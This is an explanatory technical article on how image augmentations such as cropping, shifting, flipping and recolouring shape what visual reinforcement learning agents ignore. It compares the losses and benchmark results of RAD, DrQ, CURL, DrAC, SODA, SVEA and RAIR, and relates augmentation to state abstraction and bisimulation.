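# Data augmentation as a choice of what a visual reinforcement learning agent ignores

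## What do encoders and image augmentations do in reinforcement learning?

In visual reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act from images. It might steer a simulated car, walk a jointed figure across a floor or play a video game. The agent receives pictures, chooses actions, and changes its behaviour according to a numerical score. Data augmentation, a technique taken from image recognition, alters the pictures at random during training, for instance by moving them a few pixels or changing their colours, and leaves the recorded actions and scores as they were. Three methods from 2020, RAD, DrQ and CURL, used it to train agents on far less experience than before. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found random cropping and similar alterations in almost every algorithm in the field.

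Anyone who alters an image but keeps its score assumes that the alteration doesn't matter to the task. This seems harmless for a two-pixel shift but is less clear for other alterations, and explaining why requires some terminology.

### States, actions and value

At any moment the agent's environment is in some *state*, written s. For a car, the state includes its position and speed, the course of the road and the other traffic. The agent takes an *action* a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward* r, a number by which the designers express what they want done. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives the probability of each action. Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

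G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAD, uses 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). An agent with an accurate Q for the best policy would only have to take the available action with the highest value. In practice, a neural network estimates Q, and its estimates improve with experience.

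That experience consists of short records, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward received and the state that came next. Many algorithms keep these records in a *replay buffer* and draw random batches from it, so they can learn from the same record many times. In the simulated-robot experiments of Laskin and colleagues, the buffer held 100,000 records and each batch held 512. Augmentation is usually applied as records are drawn from the buffer. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, the paper behind DrQ, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) altered the images at this stage but not the ones the agent saw while acting. A single record can therefore supply a different image each time it is drawn, always with the same action and reward.

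A single camera image doesn't contain the full state. A still photograph of a pendulum, for example, shows its position but not which way it is swinging. The usual remedy is to stack the last few frames and treat the stack as the state; Laskin and colleagues stacked three. They also altered every frame in a stack in the same way, because shifting each frame by a different random amount would make stationary objects appear to jump about and obscure real motion. Even the simplest augmentation therefore involves a decision about which information to preserve, in this case velocity.

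### From 63,504 numbers to 50

A colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels consists of 21,168 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and three stacked frames consist of 63,504. The *encoder* is the part of the network that reduces these numbers to a short vector. Kostrikov and colleagues used an encoder with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture and respond to local patterns, followed by a layer that combines the results into 50 numbers between −1 and 1. Those 50 numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such points is the *latent space*.

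The rest of the network, which chooses and evaluates actions, receives only the 50 numbers. Two pictures of a walking robot in the same posture, one against a blue sky and one against a grey sky, differ in tens of thousands of pixel values. If the encoder maps both pictures to the same 50 numbers, no later layer can respond to the difference in the sky. The same is true of a difference in posture if the encoder maps two postures to the same numbers.

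Reward alone gives an encoder little to learn from. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, such experiments provide 10,000 to 100,000 records of experience, from a few hundred attempts at the task. A large network can fit chance patterns in so little data. When they trained the same agent with five published encoder designs, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million weights, scores fell as the encoders grew. When they randomly shifted the images by up to four pixels, the designs scored higher and about the same as each other.

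Echchahed and Castro use a self-driving car in a city to illustrate what an encoder should leave out. They count the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside trees as irrelevant, and the positions of vehicles, the traffic lights, the road signs and the movements of pedestrians as essential. Ma and colleagues treat every image as a mixture of the underlying state and a *context*, which is whatever the agent doesn't need when it decides. In their driving example, the context includes the style of the buildings, the colour of the agent's car and the number of people walking beside the road.

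One survey treats the movement of pedestrians as essential, while the other treats their number as irrelevant. The two positions can be reconciled, but it is hard to see how an encoder could discard the number of people at the roadside and still track the one who steps off the kerb. Which information matters depends on what the designers want from the car, and can't be determined from the pixels alone.

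### Invariance and equivariance

Write T for an alteration of a picture x, and f for anything the network computes from the picture, such as the latent vector or a steering angle. The function f is *invariant* to T if the alteration leaves its output as it was:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

Lighting is the standard example. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) describes a system that learns to steer from recorded driving. Its designers randomly changed the brightness of each frame and kept the recorded steering angle. The correct angle for a given bend is the same at dusk as at noon.

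The function f is *equivariant* to T if its output changes in a matching way, written T′:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

The standard example here is mirroring the image. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020), which also trains a system to imitate recorded driving, flipped half of the front-camera frames left to right and reversed the sign of the steering angle, so ten degrees left became ten degrees right. For a robot arm, more values change sign. *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the position and orientation of an arm's hand with nine numbers. Mirroring the scene reverses the sign of four of them and leaves the other five and the command to open or close the gripper unchanged.

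These systems copy demonstrations instead of learning from reward, but the same definitions apply. Invariance and equivariance require different things from an encoder. A network can steer correctly in bright and dim light even if the encoder gives both pictures the same latent vector, and sharing the vector may help. Equivariant steering reverses the angle when the picture is mirrored, so the encoder must give the original and mirrored pictures different latent vectors.

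### Ten augmentations

Laskin and colleagues tested ten ways of altering the agent's images. Each one varies something at random while the action and reward stay fixed, which can train the encoder to ignore whatever varies but doesn't guarantee it.

| Augmentation | What it does to the picture | Difference it invites the encoder to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Cuts a random patch out of the picture, for example 84 × 84 pixels out of 100 × 100 | Position in the frame, and whatever lies near the edges |
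| Translate | Places the whole picture at a random spot in a larger empty frame, for example 108 × 108 | Position in the frame |
| Window | Keeps a random window and blacks out the rest, without moving anything | What the edges of the picture show |
| Grayscale | Removes the colour with some probability | Colour, as opposed to light and dark |
| Cutout | Covers a small random patch in black | Whether any one patch is visible |
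| Cutout-color | Covers a small random patch in a random colour | The same, and the colour of the obstruction |
| Flip | Mirrors the picture left to right, at random | Left and right |
| Rotate | Turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Orientation, including which way is up |
| Random convolution | Recolours the picture by passing it through a filter with random weights | The particular colours of things |
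| Color jitter | Adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness | Exact colour and lighting |

Several of these augmentations overlap. For example, Laskin and colleagues point out that a crop is both a translation and a window, because it moves the picture and removes its border.

The size of an alteration matters as much as its kind. An 84-pixel crop from a 100-pixel picture can start at any of 17 places along each side, which gives 289 versions of the picture. The shift in DrQ pads the picture by four pixels on every side and crops it back to its old size, which gives 81. Both train the encoder to ignore only limited changes in position. DrQ moves an 84-pixel-wide picture by at most four pixels in each direction, so an object on the far left never appears on the far right.

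The same operation can also mean different things in different tasks. DrQ shifts pictures of simulated robots and keeps the action unchanged. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* also shifts pictures sideways, but it corrects the steering angle for every shift, because when the road appears further left through the windscreen, the car has drifted right and has to steer back.

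### The cat and the steering wheel

Researchers developed most of these alterations for labelling photographs, where a good one is easy to recognise. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, call an augmentation *safe* to the degree that it is likely to preserve the label. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is safe because the result still shows a cat. In an experiment by Taylor and Nitschke that the survey reports, flipping images raised a classifier's accuracy on a collection of everyday objects from 48.1 to 49.7 percent, and cropping them instead raised it to 62.0 percent.

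Even in image classification, whether an augmentation is safe depends on the task. Rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, so *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), which presents a method for training image classifiers, excludes it for house-number photographs. It also excludes sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar go further and argue that every image operation changes the label if it is strong enough.

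The problem is worse in control because an agent must assign a value to every available action, and many actions have a direction, unlike a label such as "cat". Kostrikov and colleagues observe that flips and rotations don't change an object's label but would change the reward in many reinforcement learning tasks. They compared several common augmentations and kept only the random shift.

Flipping a picture without also swapping left and right in the recorded action can leave the agent with no reason to prefer one direction to the other. Suppose that on a road that bends left, steering left is worth 10 and steering right is worth −10. If the program flips only the picture, the agent sees a right-hand bend on which steering left is recorded as worth 10. The buffer also contains real right-hand bends, on which steering left is worth −10. If the road bends equally often each way and the program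 flips half of the pictures, each action appears with both values equally often on every bend. A network that minimizes the squared error learns their average, which is 0 for both steering left and steering right.

Reversing the recorded action along with the image fixes this, and Ma and colleagues warn that flips and rotations may mislead an agent without such a correction. The fix is seldom complete. *Deep Steering* (2017), on learning to drive from video, points out that a mirrored frame shows a car breaking the rule to keep right, with the yellow lane marking on the wrong side and the text on the speed-limit sign reversed. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* did not flip the frames from its side cameras, because a flip swaps the left and right viewpoints and makes the steering correction for each one wrong.

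Zhuang and colleagues trained robot policies on demonstrations from one half of a workspace, together with mirrored copies, and tested them on the other half. Robot arms are not symmetrical, so the mirrored images show the wrist on the wrong side. In one task, the best policy succeeded 93 percent of the time on the other half, nearly as often as on the half where the demonstrations were recorded. In another task, no policy succeeded more than 35 percent of the time on the other half.

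A designer who flips an image but keeps the action unchanged assumes that left and right are the same for the task, while one who also reverses the action assumes that they are different and related by a mirror. The designer has to choose one of these, or neither, before training starts, and the same goes for colour, orientation and everything else in the table. This suggests the thesis that choosing an agent's augmentations means choosing which differences between states count for it. The thesis could be false or much too strong. Training on altered images might not make the encoder drop what the alterations vary, or training on the reward might restore any difference that the task needs, despite the augmentations.

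## How do RAD, DrQ and CURL build augmentations into training?

An augmentation can change an encoder only through a *loss*, a number that measures the network's error on a batch of data. Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. Understanding what a method teaches the encoder requires finding every loss that updates the encoder's weights and working out which outputs would make each loss small.

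### The critic's loss

In the robot-control experiments of 2020, RAD, DrQ and CURL all ran on top of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that places two networks behind the encoder. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), and the *actor* chooses the actions. For a record with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, SAC computes a target:

y = r + γQ′(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the actor would now choose in s′, and Q′ is a copy of the critic whose weights follow the critic's with a delay. (The formulas here omit SAC's bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied.) The critic's loss is the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)².

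The target therefore depends on the network's own estimate for the next state. If altering the image of s′ makes that estimate less accurate, the error passes into y and then into the estimate for s.

### RAD: alter the images and change nothing else

RAD draws a batch of records, randomly alters the images of both the current and next states, and passes the batch to an unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm. When Laskin and colleagues tried six augmentations on a simulated walker, singly and in pairs, random cropping alone scored best by a wide margin.

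Nothing in RAD's loss compares one altered copy with another. The copies still influence each other, because they share a target. The program draws the same record many times, each time with a new alteration T and roughly the same y. Averaged over the alterations, the squared error splits into two parts:

mean of (Q(T(s), a) − y)² = (Q̄ − y)² + variance of Q(T(s), a)

Q̄ is the critic's average estimate over all the alterations. Suppose the target is 10, and the critic gives 9 for one crop and 11 for another. The average matches the target, but the loss is still 1, all of it from the difference between the two estimates. The loss reaches zero only if the critic gives 10 for both.

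*Regularization* is anything that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its data. Training on altered images without an extra loss is *implicit regularization*, while adding a loss that penalizes different outputs for altered copies of the same image is *explicit regularization*. Laskin and colleagues make the same distinction between RAD, which enforces consistency between altered copies implicitly, and CURL, which has a separate loss for it.

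RAD's implicit penalty applies only to the estimated value of the recorded action. The encoder could give two crops very different latent vectors without raising this penalty, as long as the critic's later layers mapped both to the same value.

### DrQ: average over several shifts

DrQ starts from the same idea and reduces the noise. Kostrikov and colleagues shift each image by up to four pixels and fill the gap at the edge by repeating the border pixels. They treat this shift as an *optimality-invariant transformation*, meaning a change to the state that leaves the value of every action as it was:

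Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every s, a and ν

The function f is the shift, and ν says how far and in which direction it goes. If the equation holds, several shifted copies of a state give several estimates of the same quantity, and their average is more reliable than any one of them. DrQ uses this twice. For record i, it averages the target over K shifted copies of the next state:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q′(f(s′ᵢ, ν′ᵢₖ), a′ᵢₖ)

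The actor chooses each action a′ᵢₖ from the corresponding shifted copy. DrQ then averages the critic's loss over M shifted copies of the current state, and over the N records in the batch:

J = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ (Q(f(sᵢ, νᵢₘ), aᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The main robot-control experiments use K = 2 and M = 2, with independent shifts for the two states. (The paper's displayed formula for the target has Q where its algorithm uses the delayed copy Q′. The version above follows the algorithm.)

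With M = 2, the disagreement between views appears in every single update. If the critic gives Q₁ and Q₂ for the two shifted copies, the loss for that record is

((Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − y)² + ((Q₁ − Q₂)/2)²

RAD's loss contains the same penalty, but only on average over many draws. DrQ's two averages leave the expected weight update unchanged, because the update depends linearly on the target and is the mean of the updates for the separate views. For a given kind of augmentation, DrQ therefore trains the encoder with the same expected updates as RAD, but with less noise. Kostrikov and colleagues note that setting K = M = 1 recovers RAD, apart from the kind of augmentation and the other settings.

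In DrQ, the actor and the critic share convolutional layers, but each has its own final layer that produces 50 numbers. Only the critic's loss trains the shared layers. The actor's loss can adjust the actor's final layer, but the actor has to work with whatever visual features the critic's loss has produced.

Shifted copies also let the agent learn more from each record. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced one update per step, on 512 records, with four updates on 128 records each. The extra updates improved DrQ's scores at 100,000 steps, but without augmentation they made overfitting worse on some tasks.

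### CURL: a loss for recognising the same moment

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, gave the encoder a second job besides supporting the critic. Given one crop of a stack of frames, the encoder has to make it possible to pick out another crop of the same stack from a batch of others. This is *contrastive learning*, and one round of it goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 stacks of frames from the replay buffer, with each frame at 100 by 100 pixels.
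2. Cut two random 84-by-84 crops from each stack, and call one the *query* and the other the *key*. Together they form a *positive pair*.
3. Turn each query into a latent vector q with the main encoder, and each key into a vector k with a second encoder of the same design.
4. Score every query against all 512 keys with the formula qᵀWk, where W is a table of 50 by 50 weights that the program learns along with the encoder.
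5. Compute the contrastive loss, and use it to correct the main encoder and W.
6. Move the second encoder's weights 5 percent of the way towards the main encoder's weights.

The second encoder, known as a momentum encoder, receives no corrections from the loss. It changes slowly, so the keys give the main encoder a fairly steady reference. Srinivas and colleagues found that the momentum encoder and the score with W both worked better than the usual alternatives, though they report this comparison on only one task, a running cheetah.

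The loss, called InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ]

where k₊ is the matching key and the sum runs over the other 511. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would drive matching crops apart, but the accompanying code uses the standard cross-entropy loss, which includes the sign. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the right key. An encoder that can't tell the stacks apart gives each key a probability of 1/512, for a loss of about 6.2. If the right key scores 10 points above every other key, the loss falls to about 0.02.

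To lower this loss, the encoder has to keep what two crops of one stack have in common and what distinguishes that stack from the rest of the batch. Keeping the crop's position doesn't help, because it differs within each pair. However, the loss treats every other stack as different, even one that shows the robot in the same posture at another time. In *A Minimalist Approach to Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Nafi and Hsu (2025) object to contrastive methods because they can push apart states that call for the same behaviour.

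CURL also passes the query crops to SAC, so the contrastive loss and the critic's loss both update the encoder, with equal weight. Srinivas and colleagues tested what happens when augmentation affects the encoder through only one of these losses. In the first test, SAC received unaltered images and only the contrastive loss used crops. Scores at 500,000 steps were still twice those of plain SAC on average, though most tasks improved further when SAC received crops too. In the second test, they stopped the critic's loss from updating the convolutional layers. The agent still came close to the best possible behaviour on most tasks, but did much worse on the running cheetah task.

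The second test matters to anyone who wants to train an encoder before rewards are available. RAD and DrQ train the encoder through rewards, while CURL's contrastive loss uses none. Srinivas and colleagues concede that RAD and DrQ are likely to score higher where rewards are plentiful, since they optimize the score directly. They recommend CURL where rewards are scarce or where one encoder is needed for several tasks.

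### One crop for the whole stack

CURL, like RAD, crops every frame in a stack at the same position so that motion between frames stays visible. With 17 possible starting points along each side, separate random crops would make a stationary object appear to jump sideways by 5.6 pixels on average from one frame to the next. These jumps would hide the movement of a leg that shifts two pixels per frame.

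With independent crops, the same body would also appear to move differently in the two members of a positive pair. The contrastive loss would then train the encoder to ignore apparent motion as well as position.

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether motion information helps CURL by training a version whose contrastive loss used single frames instead of stacks of consecutive frames. The version that used stacks did better in most environments. The exceptions were reaching with an arm and catching a ball in a cup, tasks they think an agent can solve from the visible positions alone. A single frame contains too little information for walking and running, which require balance and coordination.

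### Scores on the DeepMind Control Suite

The standard test in 2020 was the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of tasks in which an agent makes a simulated body balance, swing or walk. Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent earns at most one point per step, so the maximum score is 1,000. Researchers compared methods after 100,000 steps, or 100 attempts, to see how quickly an agent learns.

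The table gives average scores at that point over ten *seeds* (separate training runs from different random starting points). The figure after ± is the spread between runs. The DrQ column comes from Kostrikov and colleagues and the others from Laskin and colleagues. "SAC from state" is an agent that reads joint positions and velocities directly from the simulator rather than images.

| Task | SAC from pixels | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC from state |
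|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 ± 101 | 767 ± 56 | 856 ± 73 | 901 ± 104 | 811 ± 46 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 200 ± 72 | 582 ± 146 | 828 ± 27 | 759 ± 92 | 835 ± 22 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 ± 15 | 538 ± 233 | 826 ± 219 | 601 ± 213 | 746 ± 25 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 ± 12 | 299 ± 48 | 447 ± 88 | 344 ± 67 | 616 ± 18 |
| Walker, walk | 127 ± 24 | 403 ± 24 | 504 ± 191 | 612 ± 164 | 891 ± 82 |
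| Ball in cup, catch | 97 ± 27 | 769 ± 43 | 840 ± 179 | 913 ± 53 | 746 ± 91 |

The gap between plain SAC and the other image-based methods is too large to be explained by differences between random seeds. On Walker Walk, cropping alone raised the score from 127 to 504. Even after 500,000 steps, the agent without augmentation scored 42, while CURL, RAD and DrQ all scored between 902 and 921.

The ranking of RAD and DrQ is much less certain. Each leads on three tasks, and their spreads overlap on Walker Walk. The baselines also differ between papers. For SAC from state on Walker Walk, Kostrikov and colleagues report 604, while Laskin and colleagues report 891. Srinivas and colleagues report 42 for SAC from pixels on that task at 100,000 steps. However, on each of the six tasks, their average for this baseline is the same at 100,000 and 500,000 steps, which suggests they used the later figures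 for both. Within a single codebase, Kostrikov and colleagues found that larger K and M generally helped, especially on harder tasks such as the running cheetah.

These scores are now out of date. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) presented DrQ-v2, which dropped the averaging over views and went back to one random shift per image. It also replaced SAC with an older and simpler algorithm, made the replay buffer ten times larger and smoothed the shifted image slightly. As in DrQ, only the critic's loss trains the encoder. DrQ-v2 was the first method without a learned predictive model of its environment to make a simulated humanoid stand, walk and run from images. It matched DreamerV2, which does learn such a model, in a quarter of the training time. Yarats and colleagues urged researchers to stop testing on the suite's easy tasks, which they considered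 mostly solved.

### DrAC: why a policy needs a penalty of its own

RAD's recipe is less safe with algorithms that train the policy directly. A widely used one is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, updates the policy several times on that batch and then discards it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for this by weighting each record with a ratio:

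π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The ratio is the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the collecting policy gave it. Before any update, the two policies are the same, so the ratio must be 1.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that altering the stored images breaks this correction. The numerator becomes π(a | f(s)), computed from the altered image, while the denominator is still computed from the original, so the ratio can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on a recoloured one. The ratio is then 0.2 before training has changed the policy, and PPO treats the difference between the two images as a policy change.

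The critic's loss in SAC has no such ratio. It uses a record only to estimate the value of an action in a state, and the record remains valid for this purpose with an altered image if the alteration doesn't change the values.

The remedy of Raileanu and colleagues, called DrAC, computes PPO's own objective on the original images and uses the altered ones only in two penalties. One compares the policy's action probabilities for the two images, and the other compares the estimates of V(s), the expected return from a state:

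G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 and 0.9 on the altered one, the divergence is about 0.51. DrAC maximizes PPO's objective minus a multiple of the summed penalties, G_π + G_V. These explicit penalties apply to the network's outputs, so they affect the encoder only through the layers in between.

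Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. With the best augmentation for each game, DrAC's average score on new levels was 138 percent of plain PPO's, against 131 percent for RAD. The spread between runs was about 10 points, so this difference alone proves little. A more telling comparison used grayscale and random recolouring on three of the games. RAD fell well below plain PPO there, while DrAC matched or beat it with the same alterations. (Raileanu and colleagues also automated the choice of augmentation.)

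### SODA and SVEA: keep strong alterations out of the targets

Recolouring also causes trouble for SAC, but for a different reason. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) distinguish weak alterations such as small crops, which speed up learning, from strong ones, which prepare an agent for unfamiliar surroundings but can destabilize training. They used two strong alterations, random convolution and *random overlay*, which blends the agent's image half and half with an unrelated photograph.

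Their method, SODA, trains the actor and critic without the strong alterations. After every second update of this kind, it gives the encoder a separate exercise. The encoder processes an altered image, and two small extra networks convert the result into a prediction ẑ of 100 numbers. A slowly changing copy of the encoder and of one of the extra networks turns the original image into a target z*. SODA scales both vectors to length 1 and minimizes the squared distance between them:

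L = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖²

The altered image has to lead to the same vector as the original. Unlike CURL, SODA doesn't push the vectors of different states apart, so an encoder that produced the same vector for every image would satisfy this loss perfectly. Hansen and Wang argue that the reinforcement learning loss prevents this, because such an encoder would be useless for choosing actions.

Each method trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a target, with five runs per method. SAC reached an average return of 14.5 with ordinary crops, but only 0.2 when it also learned from randomly recoloured images. SODA with the same recolouring reached 14.4, so moving the alteration into a separate loss protected the training. However, it didn't make the arm robust. In a test with new colours, this version of SODA scored 1.4, against 7.2 for SAC with crops alone. SODA scored 18.0 in that test when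 it used overlays instead of recolouring.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the instability to the critic's targets. If a strong alteration changes the picture of the next state, the target changes with it at random, and the critic chases a moving number. Their method, SVEA, computes the target y from the next state without the strong alteration. It then trains the critic on both versions of the current state:

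L = ½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²

This loss has the same form as DrQ's with M = 2, except that one of the two views never has the strong alteration. It therefore contains the same implicit penalty on disagreement between the two Q-values, ((Q₁ − Q₂)/2)², and no separate loss compares the views. The actor learns only from images without the strong alteration, and its loss doesn't update the encoder.

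Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ under six augmentations on five tasks, and SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. With random convolution, DrQ could match SVEA's data efficiency by averaging over more views, but it took about six times as long to train. The team also tested agents trained in one fixed environment on random new colours. On Walker Walk, RAD scored 400, CURL 445, DrQ 520, SODA 697 and SVEA 760, with random convolution as the strong augmentation for the last two. SVEA's spread over five seeds was 145, so its lead over SODA is uncertain. The choice of augmentation mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Against video backgrounds on the same task, SVEA scored 819 with overlays but only 612 with random convolution, below DrQ's 682.

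### RAIR: compare the latent vectors directly

Nafi and Hsu asked how much of this machinery an explicit loss needs. Their method, RAIR, encodes the original image as z and the altered one as z̃, and minimizes

J = 1 − cos(z, z̃)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance in SODA's loss equals 2 − 2cos, so SODA's and RAIR's losses measure the same thing up to a factor of two. SODA measures it after its extra networks, which can absorb some of the mismatch between views. RAIR has no negative examples, momentum encoder or extra networks. It applies its loss to the encoder's output, so it trains the encoder to treat two images as one state more directly than any other method here.

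Like SODA, RAIR relies on the reinforcement learning loss to keep different states apart. Nafi and Hsu apply the cosine loss before PPO's update, arguing that the opposite order leaves the latent vectors mismatched with the policy.

They ran PPO and four augmentation methods on all 16 Procgen games, with five seeds each. The table gives average scores on new levels as a percentage of plain PPO's.

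| Augmentation | DrAC | CURL | SODA | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 136.0 | 125.1 | 131.8 | 134.0 |
| Color jitter | 119.3 | 138.3 | 129.8 | 140.4 |
| Grayscale | 95.0 | 141.1 | 136.8 | 130.9 |
| Cutout | 109.2 | 119.0 | 113.2 | 127.4 |

RAIR leads with two of the four augmentations and does well with the others, so the parts it leaves out seem to add little on these games. DrAC has the best score of any method with crops but the worst with grayscale, where it falls below PPO without augmentation.

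### Where each method applies its augmentation

For SODA and SVEA, "altered" in the table below means strongly altered, because both methods also apply small crops or shifts to all their training images.

| Method | Where the altered images enter | What trains the encoder | Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Everywhere the original images would | The unmodified reinforcement learning loss | Implicit |
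| DrQ | Two shifts of the current state and two of the next; also the actor's images | The critic's loss | Implicit |
| CURL | Two crops for the contrastive loss, one of which also goes to SAC | The contrastive loss and the critic's loss | Explicit, on scores between latent vectors; also implicit, through SAC |
| DrAC | Only the two penalties | PPO's objective and the penalties | Explicit, on action probabilities and state values |
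| SODA | Only the separate prediction loss | That loss and the reinforcement learning loss | Explicit, on vectors computed from the latent vectors |
| SVEA | One of the critic's two views of the current state | The critic's loss | Implicit |
| RAIR | Only the cosine loss | That loss and PPO's objective | Explicit, on the latent vectors themselves |

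## Which states does an augmentation make indistinguishable?

If training reduced the penalty for responding differently to altered copies of an image to zero, RAIR would give all the copies latent vectors pointing in the same direction. With DrQ, the vectors could still differ, but the critic would give an action the same value in every copy, so an agent that chooses actions by value would treat the copies alike.

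Trained networks may fall well short of this ideal, but working it out shows which differences the losses push the network to ignore, including differences between images that no loss compares.

### An assumption that training doesn't check

DrQ depends on the shift being an optimality-invariant transformation, which Kostrikov and colleagues define relative to a given task as one that satisfies Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a). The designer assumes before training that this equation holds, and nothing in training tests it. DrQ gives all shifted copies of a state the same target, computed from the reward that followed the original. The agent acts only on unaltered images, so it never observes the reward an action would have earned in an altered one. If a designer replaced the shift with an alteration that blacked out the goal, DrQ would still compute targets the same way and treat them as correct.

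Some altered images, such as one with a stripe of repeated pixels along an edge, may never occur in the environment. In that case there is no true value to check the equation against, and the equation defines the image's value. For other images the equation can be false, as when an image of a bend is mirrored but the recorded action is left unchanged.

Ma and colleagues also call optimality invariance an assumption, and warn that it holds only under strict limits on the kind and size of the alteration. They argue that random cropping satisfies it in most robot-control environments because the robot stands in the middle of the picture, so a crop removes only background. This argument depends on where the camera points, and the same crop would violate the assumption in a task whose target sits near the edge of the frame.

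### Equal values and equal futures

A *state abstraction* sorts states into groups and lets the agent treat each group as a single state. The strictest common kind is a *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a,

r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a)

P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every group C

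Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group C. Bisimilar states yield the same immediate reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, so they also yield the same rewards later.

Hansen and colleagues describe the augmentation in SVEA as a way to induce a bisimulation between a state and its altered copy. For example, mounting the camera slightly off centre would give every state a shifted copy. An action would earn the same reward in a state and its copy, and the next states would also be copies of each other. The next picture could have a different shift, because bisimulation depends only on which group of equivalent states comes next.

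However, the formal condition Hansen and colleagues state is DrQ's equation, which is weaker than bisimilarity. Suppose pressing a button in state A gives 0.99 points immediately and ends the task, while pressing it in state B gives nothing immediately and 1 point a step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing is worth 0.99 in both states, so DrQ's equation allows an augmentation to merge them. The states are not bisimilar, because their immediate rewards differ. The distinction matters if the designer later changes the discount factor. At 0.5, pressing is still worth 0.99 in A but only 0.5 in B.

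Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five kinds of abstraction by what they preserve. For a fixed task, if all the states in a group have the same optimal value for every action, the best policy for the groups is also the best for the original states, and standard Q-learning finds it. If the groups preserve only the best action and its value, planning can still find the best policy, but Q-learning may not converge. If they preserve only the best action, both planning and learning can produce a worse policy.

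Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which one variable is a colour, numbered from 0 upwards. An action called ColorUp changes the colour and carries a penalty of one point plus the current colour's number. It is never worth taking, so the colour affects only the value of a bad action. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action has to keep the colour, while one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop it. Randomizing the colour would violate DrQ's equation without changing what the agent should do, so DrQ's condition is sufficient but not necessary for merging states harmlessly.

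A correct merger can also help an agent in new situations. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses a version of the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent is told only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. It can find the goal in nearly the shortest time by tracking just eight directions of movement, rather than learning the best move for every position. An agent that learns this strategy from starting points within three steps of the goal can use it from any distance.

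Augmentation produces such groups of states indirectly, because the designer specifies alterations and finding out which states they merge takes a further step. Some methods, including the one in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), aim at bisimulation directly and use no augmentation.

### How small shifts merge distant images

If picture B shows the same scene as picture A but eight pixels further right, shifting A four pixels right and B four pixels left produces identical images, apart from the borders. If an encoder maps all shifted copies of A to one latent vector and does the same for B, the two vectors must be equal because A and B have a shifted copy in common, even though no loss has compared A with B.

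If a picture C is eight pixels to the right of B, and a picture D is eight pixels to the right of C, then A and D are 24 pixels apart and have no shifted copy in common. The encoder must still give them the same vector, because A matches B, B matches C and C matches D. DrQ shifts each image by at most four pixels, but two images can merge at any distance if the training data contain the images in between. If there is a gap of nine pixels with no images inside it, the encoder no longer has to give the images on either side the same vector.

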